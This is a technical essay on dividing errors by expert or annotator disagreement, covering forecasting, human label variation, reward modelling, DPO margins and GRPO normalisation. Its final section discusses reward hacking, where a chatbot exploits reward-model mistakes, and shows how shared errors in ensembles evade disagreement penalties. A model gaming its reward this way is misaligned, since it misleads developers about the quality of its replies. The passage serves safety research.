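Rich and Tracy found that forecasters who disagreed more with the others were less accurate. They had first removed the differences between survey dates, which accounted for most of the variation in accuracy because some periods were hard for everyone. So among people forecasting at the same time, those further from the group also tended to be further from the truth. Individual errors alone would produce that pattern. To justify dividing errors by disagreement, we would need to know that the whole group's errors are larger on questions where its members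 disagree more.

Disagreement and uncertainty can also move in opposite directions. A February note from the Banque de France (2026) reports that euro area forecasters' expectations for 2026 inflation had nearly all converged close to the European Central Bank's 2% target, yet the range of outcomes each forecaster considered possible remained exceptionally wide. An official target can reduce disagreement by giving forecasters the same natural answer, without making inflation more predictable. Dividing a model's inflation errors by disagreement in such a period would make ordinary errors look very serious.

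A survey about AI gives more direct evidence of shared error. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict several developments by the end of 2025, and many respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If they had been well calibrated and their errors independent, roughly 72–88% of the ranges should have contained the answer on every question. In the results published by Epoch AI, the average over seven questions was about 77%, so the respondents were quite well calibrated overall. But the share was 87% for one coding benchmark and only 58% for the revenue of three leading AI companies, which is well below the expected range and suggests that many respondents made the same error.

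Part of the error in the revenue forecasts had a shared cause. The survey gave everyone a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on outdated numbers for OpenAI, when the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from the correct figure would have given $21.8 billion. The actual result was $30.4 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for at most about 40% of the error.

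### What is hard for people and what is hard for AI

Expert disagreement might not show how hard a question is for an AI system, even if it showed exactly how hard the question is for experts. Dividing the system's error by the experts' spread makes sense only if disagreement shows both, because this method assumes that the system's typical error is the same multiple of the spread on every item.

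In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) tested whether image classifiers are uncertain about the images that people label differently. They trained eight models and used two datasets with many human labels per image. One contains 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 51 people. The other contains 3,572 images of faces, each labelled with an emotion by up to ten people.

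| | Animals and vehicles | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which people disagreed | 64.4% | 72.0% |
| Images on which the models disagreed | 16.5% | 43.7% |
| Images on which people disagreed but all eight models agreed | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement | 0.24–0.35 | 0.41–0.55 |

The correlations are positive but weak, particularly for animals and vehicles. The models were right about all but 8 of the 5,044 photographs on which only people disagreed, so Singh and Pakrashi's view of such images as a critical failure of the models seems too harsh for the photographs. A single dissenter among 51 people was enough to count as disagreement. If each person slipped on 2% of the images, 64% of the images would have at least one dissenter, almost exactly the share observed. Many of the dissenting labels were not random slips, since people tended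 to confuse similar animals such as deer and horses, but few of these images were hard for the models.

The limits of human disagreement are clearer with the faces, where disagreement among the models seems to be a better guide to their errors. Judged by the human majority, most of the models chose the wrong emotion on 9% of the faces where only the people disagreed, and on 36% of those where the models also disagreed with one another. An evaluator who scaled errors by human disagreement would make similar allowances for both groups. Reward-model ensembles also rely on disagreement among models to identify likely errors. But models can share errors, as experts do, and all eight agreed on the wrong emotion for 103 faces.

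The eight classifiers are small by current standards, and larger models might match human disagreement more closely. The classifiers also had only one label per image to train on, so they could not learn which images people disagree about.

The difference between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI also appears across whole benchmarks. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used a statistical model that puts the capability of AI systems and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale, and added groups of people as if they were AI systems. The results looked sensible for technical and scientific benchmarks, with average people at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54 and experts in the field at 2.54. But the researchers had to leave out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense, to get these results. With all 38 included, average people ranked above the experts in capability.

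That odd result arose because the scale measures what AI systems have found hard. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which were easy for them but had long been difficult for AI, while the experts had mostly taken science tests. Missing data made the problem worse. When the researchers estimated scores for the tests each group hadn't taken, most expert groups moved back above average people. Still, AI systems can often fail a question that nearly everyone answers correctly, and dividing by the very small human spread makes those errors look enormous. That helps find failures that would surprise people, but it doesn't show how large an error to expect from a competent AI system.

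Disagreement may also depend more on the annotators than on the item. Chew and colleagues analysed sentence pairs from an existing dataset, whose four annotators had also judged whether each label and its explanation made sense. Of the variation in these verdicts that the researchers could attribute to a source, they estimated that 49% came from differences in how strict the annotators were, 40% from differences between items, and 10% from particular pairs of annotators who tended to accept or reject each other's reasoning.

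When the researchers instead analysed which labels the annotators had later rejected as their own mistakes, almost all the attributable variation came from the annotators and almost none from the items. They conclude that the disagreement mainly reflects stable differences between people. The exact shares are very uncertain because there were only four annotators. But if the conclusion is right, a different panel could disagree about different items, which would change the scaled errors.

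### How many experts it takes to measure disagreement

The spread is unreliable even as a measure of individual error when few experts answer. Suppose n experts' errors follow a normal distribution and their answers have a standard deviation of 1, calculated with n − 1 in the denominator. The 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from √((n − 1)/b) to √((n − 1)/a), where a and b cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

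| Number of experts | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | Average inflation of scaled errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 77% |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 9% |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 1% |

If a model misses by 3 points and three experts have a standard deviation of 1, the scaled error is 3. Dividing by the true standard deviation instead could give anything from about 0.5 to 5.8. By the convention in laboratory testing, results in that range run from acceptable to requiring corrective action.

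The last column of the table shows the bias from dividing by a noisy number. The scaled error grows more when the experts happen to agree more closely than usual than it shrinks when they happen to disagree more. With two experts, the average inflation is infinite. The bias is the same for every model that answers the same items, so it doesn't favour any of them on average, but it gives far too much weight to items on which a few experts agreed by luck.

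Item 3 may be an example. If the true standard deviation of expert answers were 20, two experts would still answer within 4 points of each other about 11% of the time. The evaluator could not tell this chance agreement from real agreement. Averaging the spread over similar items would give a steadier estimate, but it assumes that experts disagree equally about those items.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) asked how many human ratings it takes to show that one model is better than another. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings of toxic and offensive text, with five raters per item. They then used these distributions to simulate much larger datasets, an ideal model and a slightly worse one.

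Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many of the metrics. With 1,000 items, the difference in mean absolute error became statistically significant only with at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, which few test sets have. When the total number of ratings was fixed, it often helped to use fewer items and more raters per item, sometimes as many as 100. More raters help because the reference for each item is the average human rating. If few people rate an item, some of a model's apparent error is noise in that average, much as small panels can bias estimates of the human ceiling.

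The best balance between items and raters depends on the metric. If the evaluator only counts how often one model is closer to the human average than the other, extra items help more than extra raters, because a small change in the average often doesn't change which model is closer. The figure of 25 raters also shouldn't serve as a general rule. The real datasets had too few ratings per item to show how opinions on a single item are distributed, so Homan and colleagues had to assume a distribution. They also treated the human ratings as the truth, which assumes that the raters share no errors.

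In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) tested whether rankings of AI systems change when the annotators change. They ranked the systems using all the annotators, then random subsets, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Majority labels are fragile in this test because removing one annotator can change a label decided by one vote. Such a change affects the ranking only if the systems' scores are close.

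Their alternative estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives partial credit when the right label is uncertain. Suppose three annotators, each right 80% of the time, judge whether an answer is correct, and both verdicts are equally likely beforehand. If they split two to one in favour of the answer, it gets full credit under the majority label but 0.8 under this method.

On MT-Bench, a set of expert judgements of chatbot replies, annotators were unanimous on only 16.6% of the replies. The new method gave the most stable rankings there, and the majority label gave the least stable. On a dataset about abusive conversations, where 78.4% of the labels were unanimous, every method always produced the same ranking. This is limited evidence because the dataset contains only two systems, so a ranking involves only one comparison. On a small set of medical summaries, the majority label was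 slightly more stable than the new method, which needs enough labels to estimate each annotator's reliability.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. Bonagiri and colleagues assume that annotators err independently, given the correct answer. Under that assumption, if three annotators are each right 80% of the time, their unanimous answers are right 98.5% of the time. But if all three learned the same rule and therefore make the same mistakes, their unanimous answers are right only 80% of the time, because the second and third votes add no information. Replacing one of them with someone else who learned the same rule would leave the ranking just as stable.

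More experts can't reveal an error that they all share, so an evaluator needs some items with known answers. If the errors of the expert mean are independent and normally distributed around zero, 50 such items are enough to estimate their typical size fairly well, including the shared error. An estimate of 1, for example, would have a 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.24. The estimate would be an average for that kind of question, not a separate figure for each item. The items also have to be different enough for their errors to be independent. The errors in 50 forecasts of US inflation from 2021, for example, would mostly come from the same mistake.

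## What scaling does when scores train a model

A badly scaled score on a leaderboard misleads readers. When developers train a model on the score, the scaling also affects the model, because it determines which mistakes the training corrects most strongly.

### What a split vote tells a reward model

Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. Annotators compare two replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred reply a higher number, called its reward. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies with high rewards.

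Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If replies A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 75% of people prefer A, the formula implies a reward gap of ln(75/25) = 1.10. A 95/5 split implies a gap of 2.94.

The formula assumes that people's choices are equally noisy on every prompt. To drop that assumption, we can divide the gap by a noise scale q:

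1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)/q))

The votes then no longer determine the gap:

| Reward gap | Noise scale q | Scaled gap | Share preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 4.39 | 4 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 2.94 | 1 | 2.94 | 95% |
| 0.74 | 0.25 | 2.94 | 95% |

A large gap with a lot of noise can give the same split of votes as a small gap with little noise. Collecting more votes doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it only measures the split more precisely. An ordinary reward model sets q to 1 and learns the scaled gap, so it already divides by disagreement, whether or not its developers want it to.

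This can hide serious errors. Suppose one of two replies recommends a dangerous drug dose. Half the annotators notice and reject it, and the other half choose at random, so the vote is 75/25 against it. In another pair, one reply has a typo, and the vote is 95/5 against it. The reward model learns a gap between the two replies' rewards of 1.10 for the dangerous dose and 2.94 for the typo.

Many developers train on the majority label instead, which discards the split. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. They trained a reward model on combined helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5. The ratings it predicted for the two replies in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 when no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and by 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite replies. The predicted ratings were therefore almost as far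 apart when people disagreed about which reply was better as when they agreed. Training on every individual vote didn't solve the problem. A model that predicted a distribution of rewards distinguished the two kinds of pair better.

### Using anchors to separate the gap from the noise

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each reply both an average reward r and a standard deviation s. The probability that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 is

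Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This model has the same problem as before, because doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

They fix the scale with two anchors, which are yes-or-no labels for whether a single reply is better than a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the probabilities of passing the two thresholds. Then

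s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. A reply with an 84% chance of passing the low threshold and a 16% chance of passing the high one has r = 0 and s = 1. A reply with chances of 69% and 31% also has r = 0, but its s is 2. The anchors can distinguish the two replies because they compare each one with a fixed standard instead of with another reply.

After training on one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model chose the better reply on 71.7% of pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The version with standard deviations but no anchors reached 73.2%, and three versions with anchors reached 78.4–82.1%. On another benchmark, one of the anchored models scored slightly lower than the ordinary one (58.2% against 59.3%), although anchors helped on that benchmark after training on other datasets.

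These results show that the extra labels are useful, but not that s measures human disagreement. The labels came from an existing reward model or from AI judges, so some of the improvement may come from learning a stronger model's opinions. Each reply got only one score, which the researchers compared with both thresholds. The model therefore had to infer the spread partly from how unpredictable the scores were across similar replies, and an AI judge's scores can be unpredictable even where people agree.

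Fang and colleagues also used the standard deviation to choose among several replies to a prompt. When they subtracted a larger multiple of it from the reward, the chosen replies scored higher on a separate reward model. Subtraction is safer than division here because rewards can be negative. Dividing a reward of −4 by a standard deviation of 4 gives −1, which ranks above a reward of −2 with a standard deviation of 1, since that stays at −2.

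### Scaling the margin between two replies

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. It treats a reply's reward as proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. Some datasets record how strongly each annotator preferred one reply to the other, and developers can use that strength to set a margin by which the preferred reply's reward should exceed the other's.

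Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add a noise scale q for each prompt. They compare two formulas:

- gap/q − margin
- (gap − margin)/q

Suppose the margin and q are both 2. With gap/q − margin, the preferred reply needs a reward lead of more than 4 to exceed the margin. With (gap − margin)/q, it needs a lead of more than 2, the same as on any other prompt. Near that point, though, the training responds half as strongly as it would if q were 1. Requiring a bigger lead on a noisier prompt makes sense only if annotators mean "much better" relative to that prompt's usual noise.

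To test whether stated strength predicts agreement, they held out one annotator at a time and kept the cases in which the others all preferred the same reply. The held-out annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time when the others' average preference was weak, and every time when it was moderate or strong. So strength predicts agreement, but perfect agreement on 3,929 votes is suspiciously good for raw human judgements. The public release of an earlier dataset in the same series excluded high-disagreement samples, and similar filtering might explain this result.

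The researchers couldn't estimate q separately for each prompt, because the reward gap can't be separated from the noise with a single comparison, and only 12 of the 22,756 training prompts had comparisons that made this possible even in theory. Instead, they trained five pilot models, compared the pilots' reward gaps with the margins on prompts those pilots hadn't seen, and trained a small network that takes a prompt and predicts a scale between 0.5 and 2.

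Here is how often the resulting chatbots beat one trained with ordinary DPO, using an 8-billion-parameter model and the formula (gap − margin)/q:

| Method | Win rate on 400 prompts | Win rate on 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, constant scale | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Margin, learned scale | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Margin, length correction, constant scale | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Margin, length correction, learned scale | 68.0% | 65.3% |

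The learned scale added only about one percentage point by itself, but 6–9 points when the rewards were also corrected for reply length. Khorasani and colleagues prove that variation in length alone can distort the fitted scale, which may explain part of this difference. The results come from one training run per method, and a reward model judged the replies.

Khorasani and colleagues don't claim the fitted scale is annotator noise. It may also reflect difficult tasks, vague prompts or mistakes by the pilot models. Their results therefore support giving some prompts less weight in training but are weak evidence for dividing by human disagreement.

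### Agreement as a sign of strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement more directly. It assumes that annotators agree more when one reply is much better, and trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the two replies' scores when agreement is higher. The method uses only the order of the comparisons by agreement, so nobody has to decide how much larger the gap should be.

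Suppose comparison 1 had more agreement than comparison 2, and the model gives them gaps s₁ and s₂. Training maximises

[exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1)] × [exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)]

The second factor is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability for comparison 2. The first rewards the model for making s₁ positive and larger than s₂.

With four annotators per comparison, using their agreement this way raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, averaged over 30 training runs. It matched the ordinary model's final accuracy with about 30% fewer comparisons. Using annotators' stated preference strength raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance, and using response times did worse still. Agreement is therefore a useful training signal, at least in this dataset.

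The level of agreement is a poor measure of how strongly people feel when their strong preferences conflict. If half the annotators strongly prefer a reply that refuses a request and half strongly prefer one that complies, the method treats the comparison as a weak preference. Zhang and colleagues found strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of pairs in one dataset and 15% in the other. A small reward gap between the two replies may be a reasonable compromise for a chatbot that serves everyone, but it doesn't show whether people were indifferent or deeply divided.

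The method also gives the dangerous dose from the earlier example a smaller gap than it gives the typo. Developers who know an error is dangerous need to give it a larger penalty themselves, since one won't result from annotator agreement.

### Dropping weak preferences from tests

When researchers test a reward model, they often keep only the clear preferences, which gives every contested case a weight of zero.

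*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like chatbot replies that draw on their personal history. Ten participants came back after three days and repeated some of their judgements:

| Original preference | Repeated judgements | Same reply preferred again |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% |

Because the slight preferences were less consistent, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" ones, which left 291 pairs from 821 usable judgements. The evidence for that decision is weak, because the two kinds of preference differed in consistency by 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11 even before accounting for the judgements coming from only ten people.

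The filtered test revealed a real failure. An AI judge predicted 58.1% of the strong preferences, and a widely used reward model that saw the participants' memories predicted 52.9%. Always choosing the reply without personal memories would have scored 55.0%. The reward model favoured the personalised reply in 81.1% of pairs, while people favoured it in 45.0%. Since these were all strong preferences, participants' indifference probably doesn't explain the mismatch.

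The researchers' own model reached 72.8%, which they describe as approaching the participants' 73.9% consistency. But a model could score higher than the participants' consistency, for the same reason that it could score higher than the agreement between annotators. The filtered test also doesn't measure how the model handles the slight preferences and ties, which made up most of the judgements.

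Better instructions can make some of this filtering unnecessary. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built *Multimodal RewardBench* to test models that judge replies about images. They dropped preference comparisons when all three annotators gave different answers or the majority called it a tie. In earlier pilot studies, after they told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, unanimous judgements of correctness rose from 61% to 75%. The new instructions clarified the task but also narrowed it by having annotators ignore ambiguous details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil.

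Dropping contested items can also make a test fairer. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently picked a winner even where people disagreed, and so penalised chatbots that refused unsafe requests or asked what a vague prompt meant. They propose detecting prompts that divide people and removing them from the benchmark. That stops the benchmark from penalising cautious replies, but a separate test is still needed to see how a chatbot handles divisive requests.

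### Votes without a settled preference

All these methods assume that a vote expresses at least a weak preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often false. Surveys have long shown that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and often form a preference only when asked.

Annotators who rate the same or similar items more than once can give very different scores. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting on three occasions, and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded request with the same meaning. The same person's ratings of closely matching items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in another.

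In one dataset, the researchers classified 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical reply differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference the person had formed on the spot. These figures don't show how common such votes are, because the researchers chose the 44 cases for their inconsistency. They also based the classification partly on the content, so some of the cases involving greetings may reflect careless clicking.

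In the harm dataset, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency, but the rating scale may explain part of this link, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent people may therefore favour those with extreme views.

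A common objection is that better noise models could handle all this. For example, a reward model can treat someone choosing A in 75% of contexts as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this objection for preferences that vary with context for good reasons, but not for answers that are random or depend on irrelevant wording. Random choices about a greeting can fit a reward gap of zero, but a model that learns from one such choice will still treat it as evidence of a difference.

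As with soft labels, repeating a few questions would help separate random answers from stable disagreement. Developers could then ignore random votes while keeping a consistent minority's preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether this produces a better reward model.

### Dividing by the spread of a model's own attempts

Training can also divide by disagreement when no human votes are involved. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used way to train language models, the model attempts each problem several times and every attempt gets a reward. The training then calculates each attempt's advantage:

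advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes similar attempts more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and a share p of the attempts are correct, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The advantages are then:

| Success rate | Correct answer, no division | Wrong answer, no division | Correct answer, with division | Wrong answer, with division |
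|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.33 | −3.00 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.10 | −9.9 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes one failure count about ten times as much at a 99% success rate as at 50%. Without the division, it counts only about twice as much. A group needs 100 attempts for a single failure to get a scaled score of −9.9. In a group of eight, a single failure gets −2.65.

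*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised GRPO for optimisation biases and proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). Dr. GRPO drops the division because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems, which the paper calls a difficulty bias. It also changes how training averages over reply length, because the original method could encourage longer wrong answers.

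*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, illustrates the bias with a group that splits seven to one, and warns that the formula almost ignores contested problems. That warning is overstated, because an evenly split group still has more influence than a seven-to-one group. With division by the standard deviation, the sizes of the eight advantages add up to 8 in the evenly split group and 5.3 in the seven-to-one group. Without it, they add up to 4 and 1.75. Division therefore reduces the evenly split group's influence from about 2.3 times that of the other group to about 1.5 times.

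*DisCO* (2025) replies to the critics that dropping the division doesn't remove the difficulty bias, because problems are still weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. That weight is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. Easy problems have very little influence because nearly all attempts at them get the same reward.

Much of this dispute is about what the training should maximise. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate p, while GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p. Raising the success rate on one problem from 99% to 100% increases GRPO's objective about as much as raising it on another from 50% to 60%. This objective is sensible for a system that must almost never fail, but not for one whose users mainly want more problems solved.

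In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge and Liang (2026) show that the division works like an automatic step size, with larger steps on problems where the rewards vary little, and prove that this speeds up training under certain conditions. With a 7-billion-parameter model, though, they found no statistically significant difference between the normalisation methods. The choice of method may matter less in practice than in theory, at least when rewards are reliable.

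The choice matters more when rewards are unreliable. Suppose a model always answers correctly but the grader wrongly rejects 1% of its answers. The measured success rate is 99%, and every failure that training penalizes so heavily is the grader's mistake. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that the less rewards vary, the more the division can amplify noise in training.

Scores from a reward model are particularly vulnerable to this scaling. If two replies score 0.51 and 0.50, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of 1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 0.9 and 0.1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two attempts per prompt, the division keeps only which reply scored higher. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved the quality and variety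 of replies when the rewards came from a Bradley–Terry model, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

Small groups also introduce a bias. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no failure 92% of the time. The standard deviation is then zero and the group contributes nothing to training. Nearly all the other groups have exactly one failure, so in those groups the model appears to solve the problem 87.5% of the time. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the bias but doesn't remove it.

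In forecasting, division can make a model overconfident. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model makes two forecasts, 69% and 71%. If the event happens, the higher forecast has the better Brier score by 0.012. If it doesn't, the higher forecast is worse by 0.028. These differences cancel out on average (0.7 × 0.012 = 0.3 × 0.028), so without division, training doesn't push the model away from 70%.

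Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The higher forecast gets an advantage of 1 with probability 70% and −1 with probability 30%, or 0.4 on average, so training pushes the model towards higher forecasts. The same happens with forecasts of 89% and 91%, so training keeps pushing forecasts up even when the model is already overconfident. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found this effect in experiments and analysed it for a logarithmic score. Without the division, the training signal was approximately unbiased and the forecasts were calibrated.

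Standardised scores have the same flaw in forecasting tournaments, where the divisor also depends on the outcome. The flaw probably does more harm in training, because training changes the model's forecasts whether or not anyone is trying to game the score.

### Penalising disagreement between reward models

A chatbot can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, for example by writing in a style that the reward model overrates. Developers call this reward hacking. One defence is to train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and to distrust a high average reward when they disagree. A simple version subtracts the standard deviation of their scores from the mean:

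| Reply | True quality | Scores from three reward models | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Answer that one model overrates | 4 | 4, 4, 13 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Answer that all models overrate | 4 | 8, 9, 10 | 9 | 8.2 |

The penalty keeps the answer that only one reward model overrated from beating the sound answer. It doesn't stop the answer that all three overrated, because the spread among reward models, like the spread among human experts, doesn't reflect an error they all share.

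Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found this limit in practice in *Helping or Herding?*. Ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking and did better than single models. They worked best when each member had its own initial training on large amounts of text, rather than only its own later training on preferences. But even with these ensembles, the chatbot still exploited some mistakes, because all the members made similar ones.

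Training several reward models from scratch takes a lot of compute, so developers often use ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of a network but have separate final layers. It also cites a comparison in which ensembles whose members each had their own small set of added weights prevented reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final layer. That fits the same explanation, since members with more in common probably share more mistakes.

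Training can make these shared mistakes matter more over time. A penalty on disagreement discourages replies that only some of the reward models overrate, so the mistakes that earn the most reward are replies that all of them overrate. Developers should therefore have people check some of the replies that every reward model scores highly, even though the low disagreement makes them look safe.
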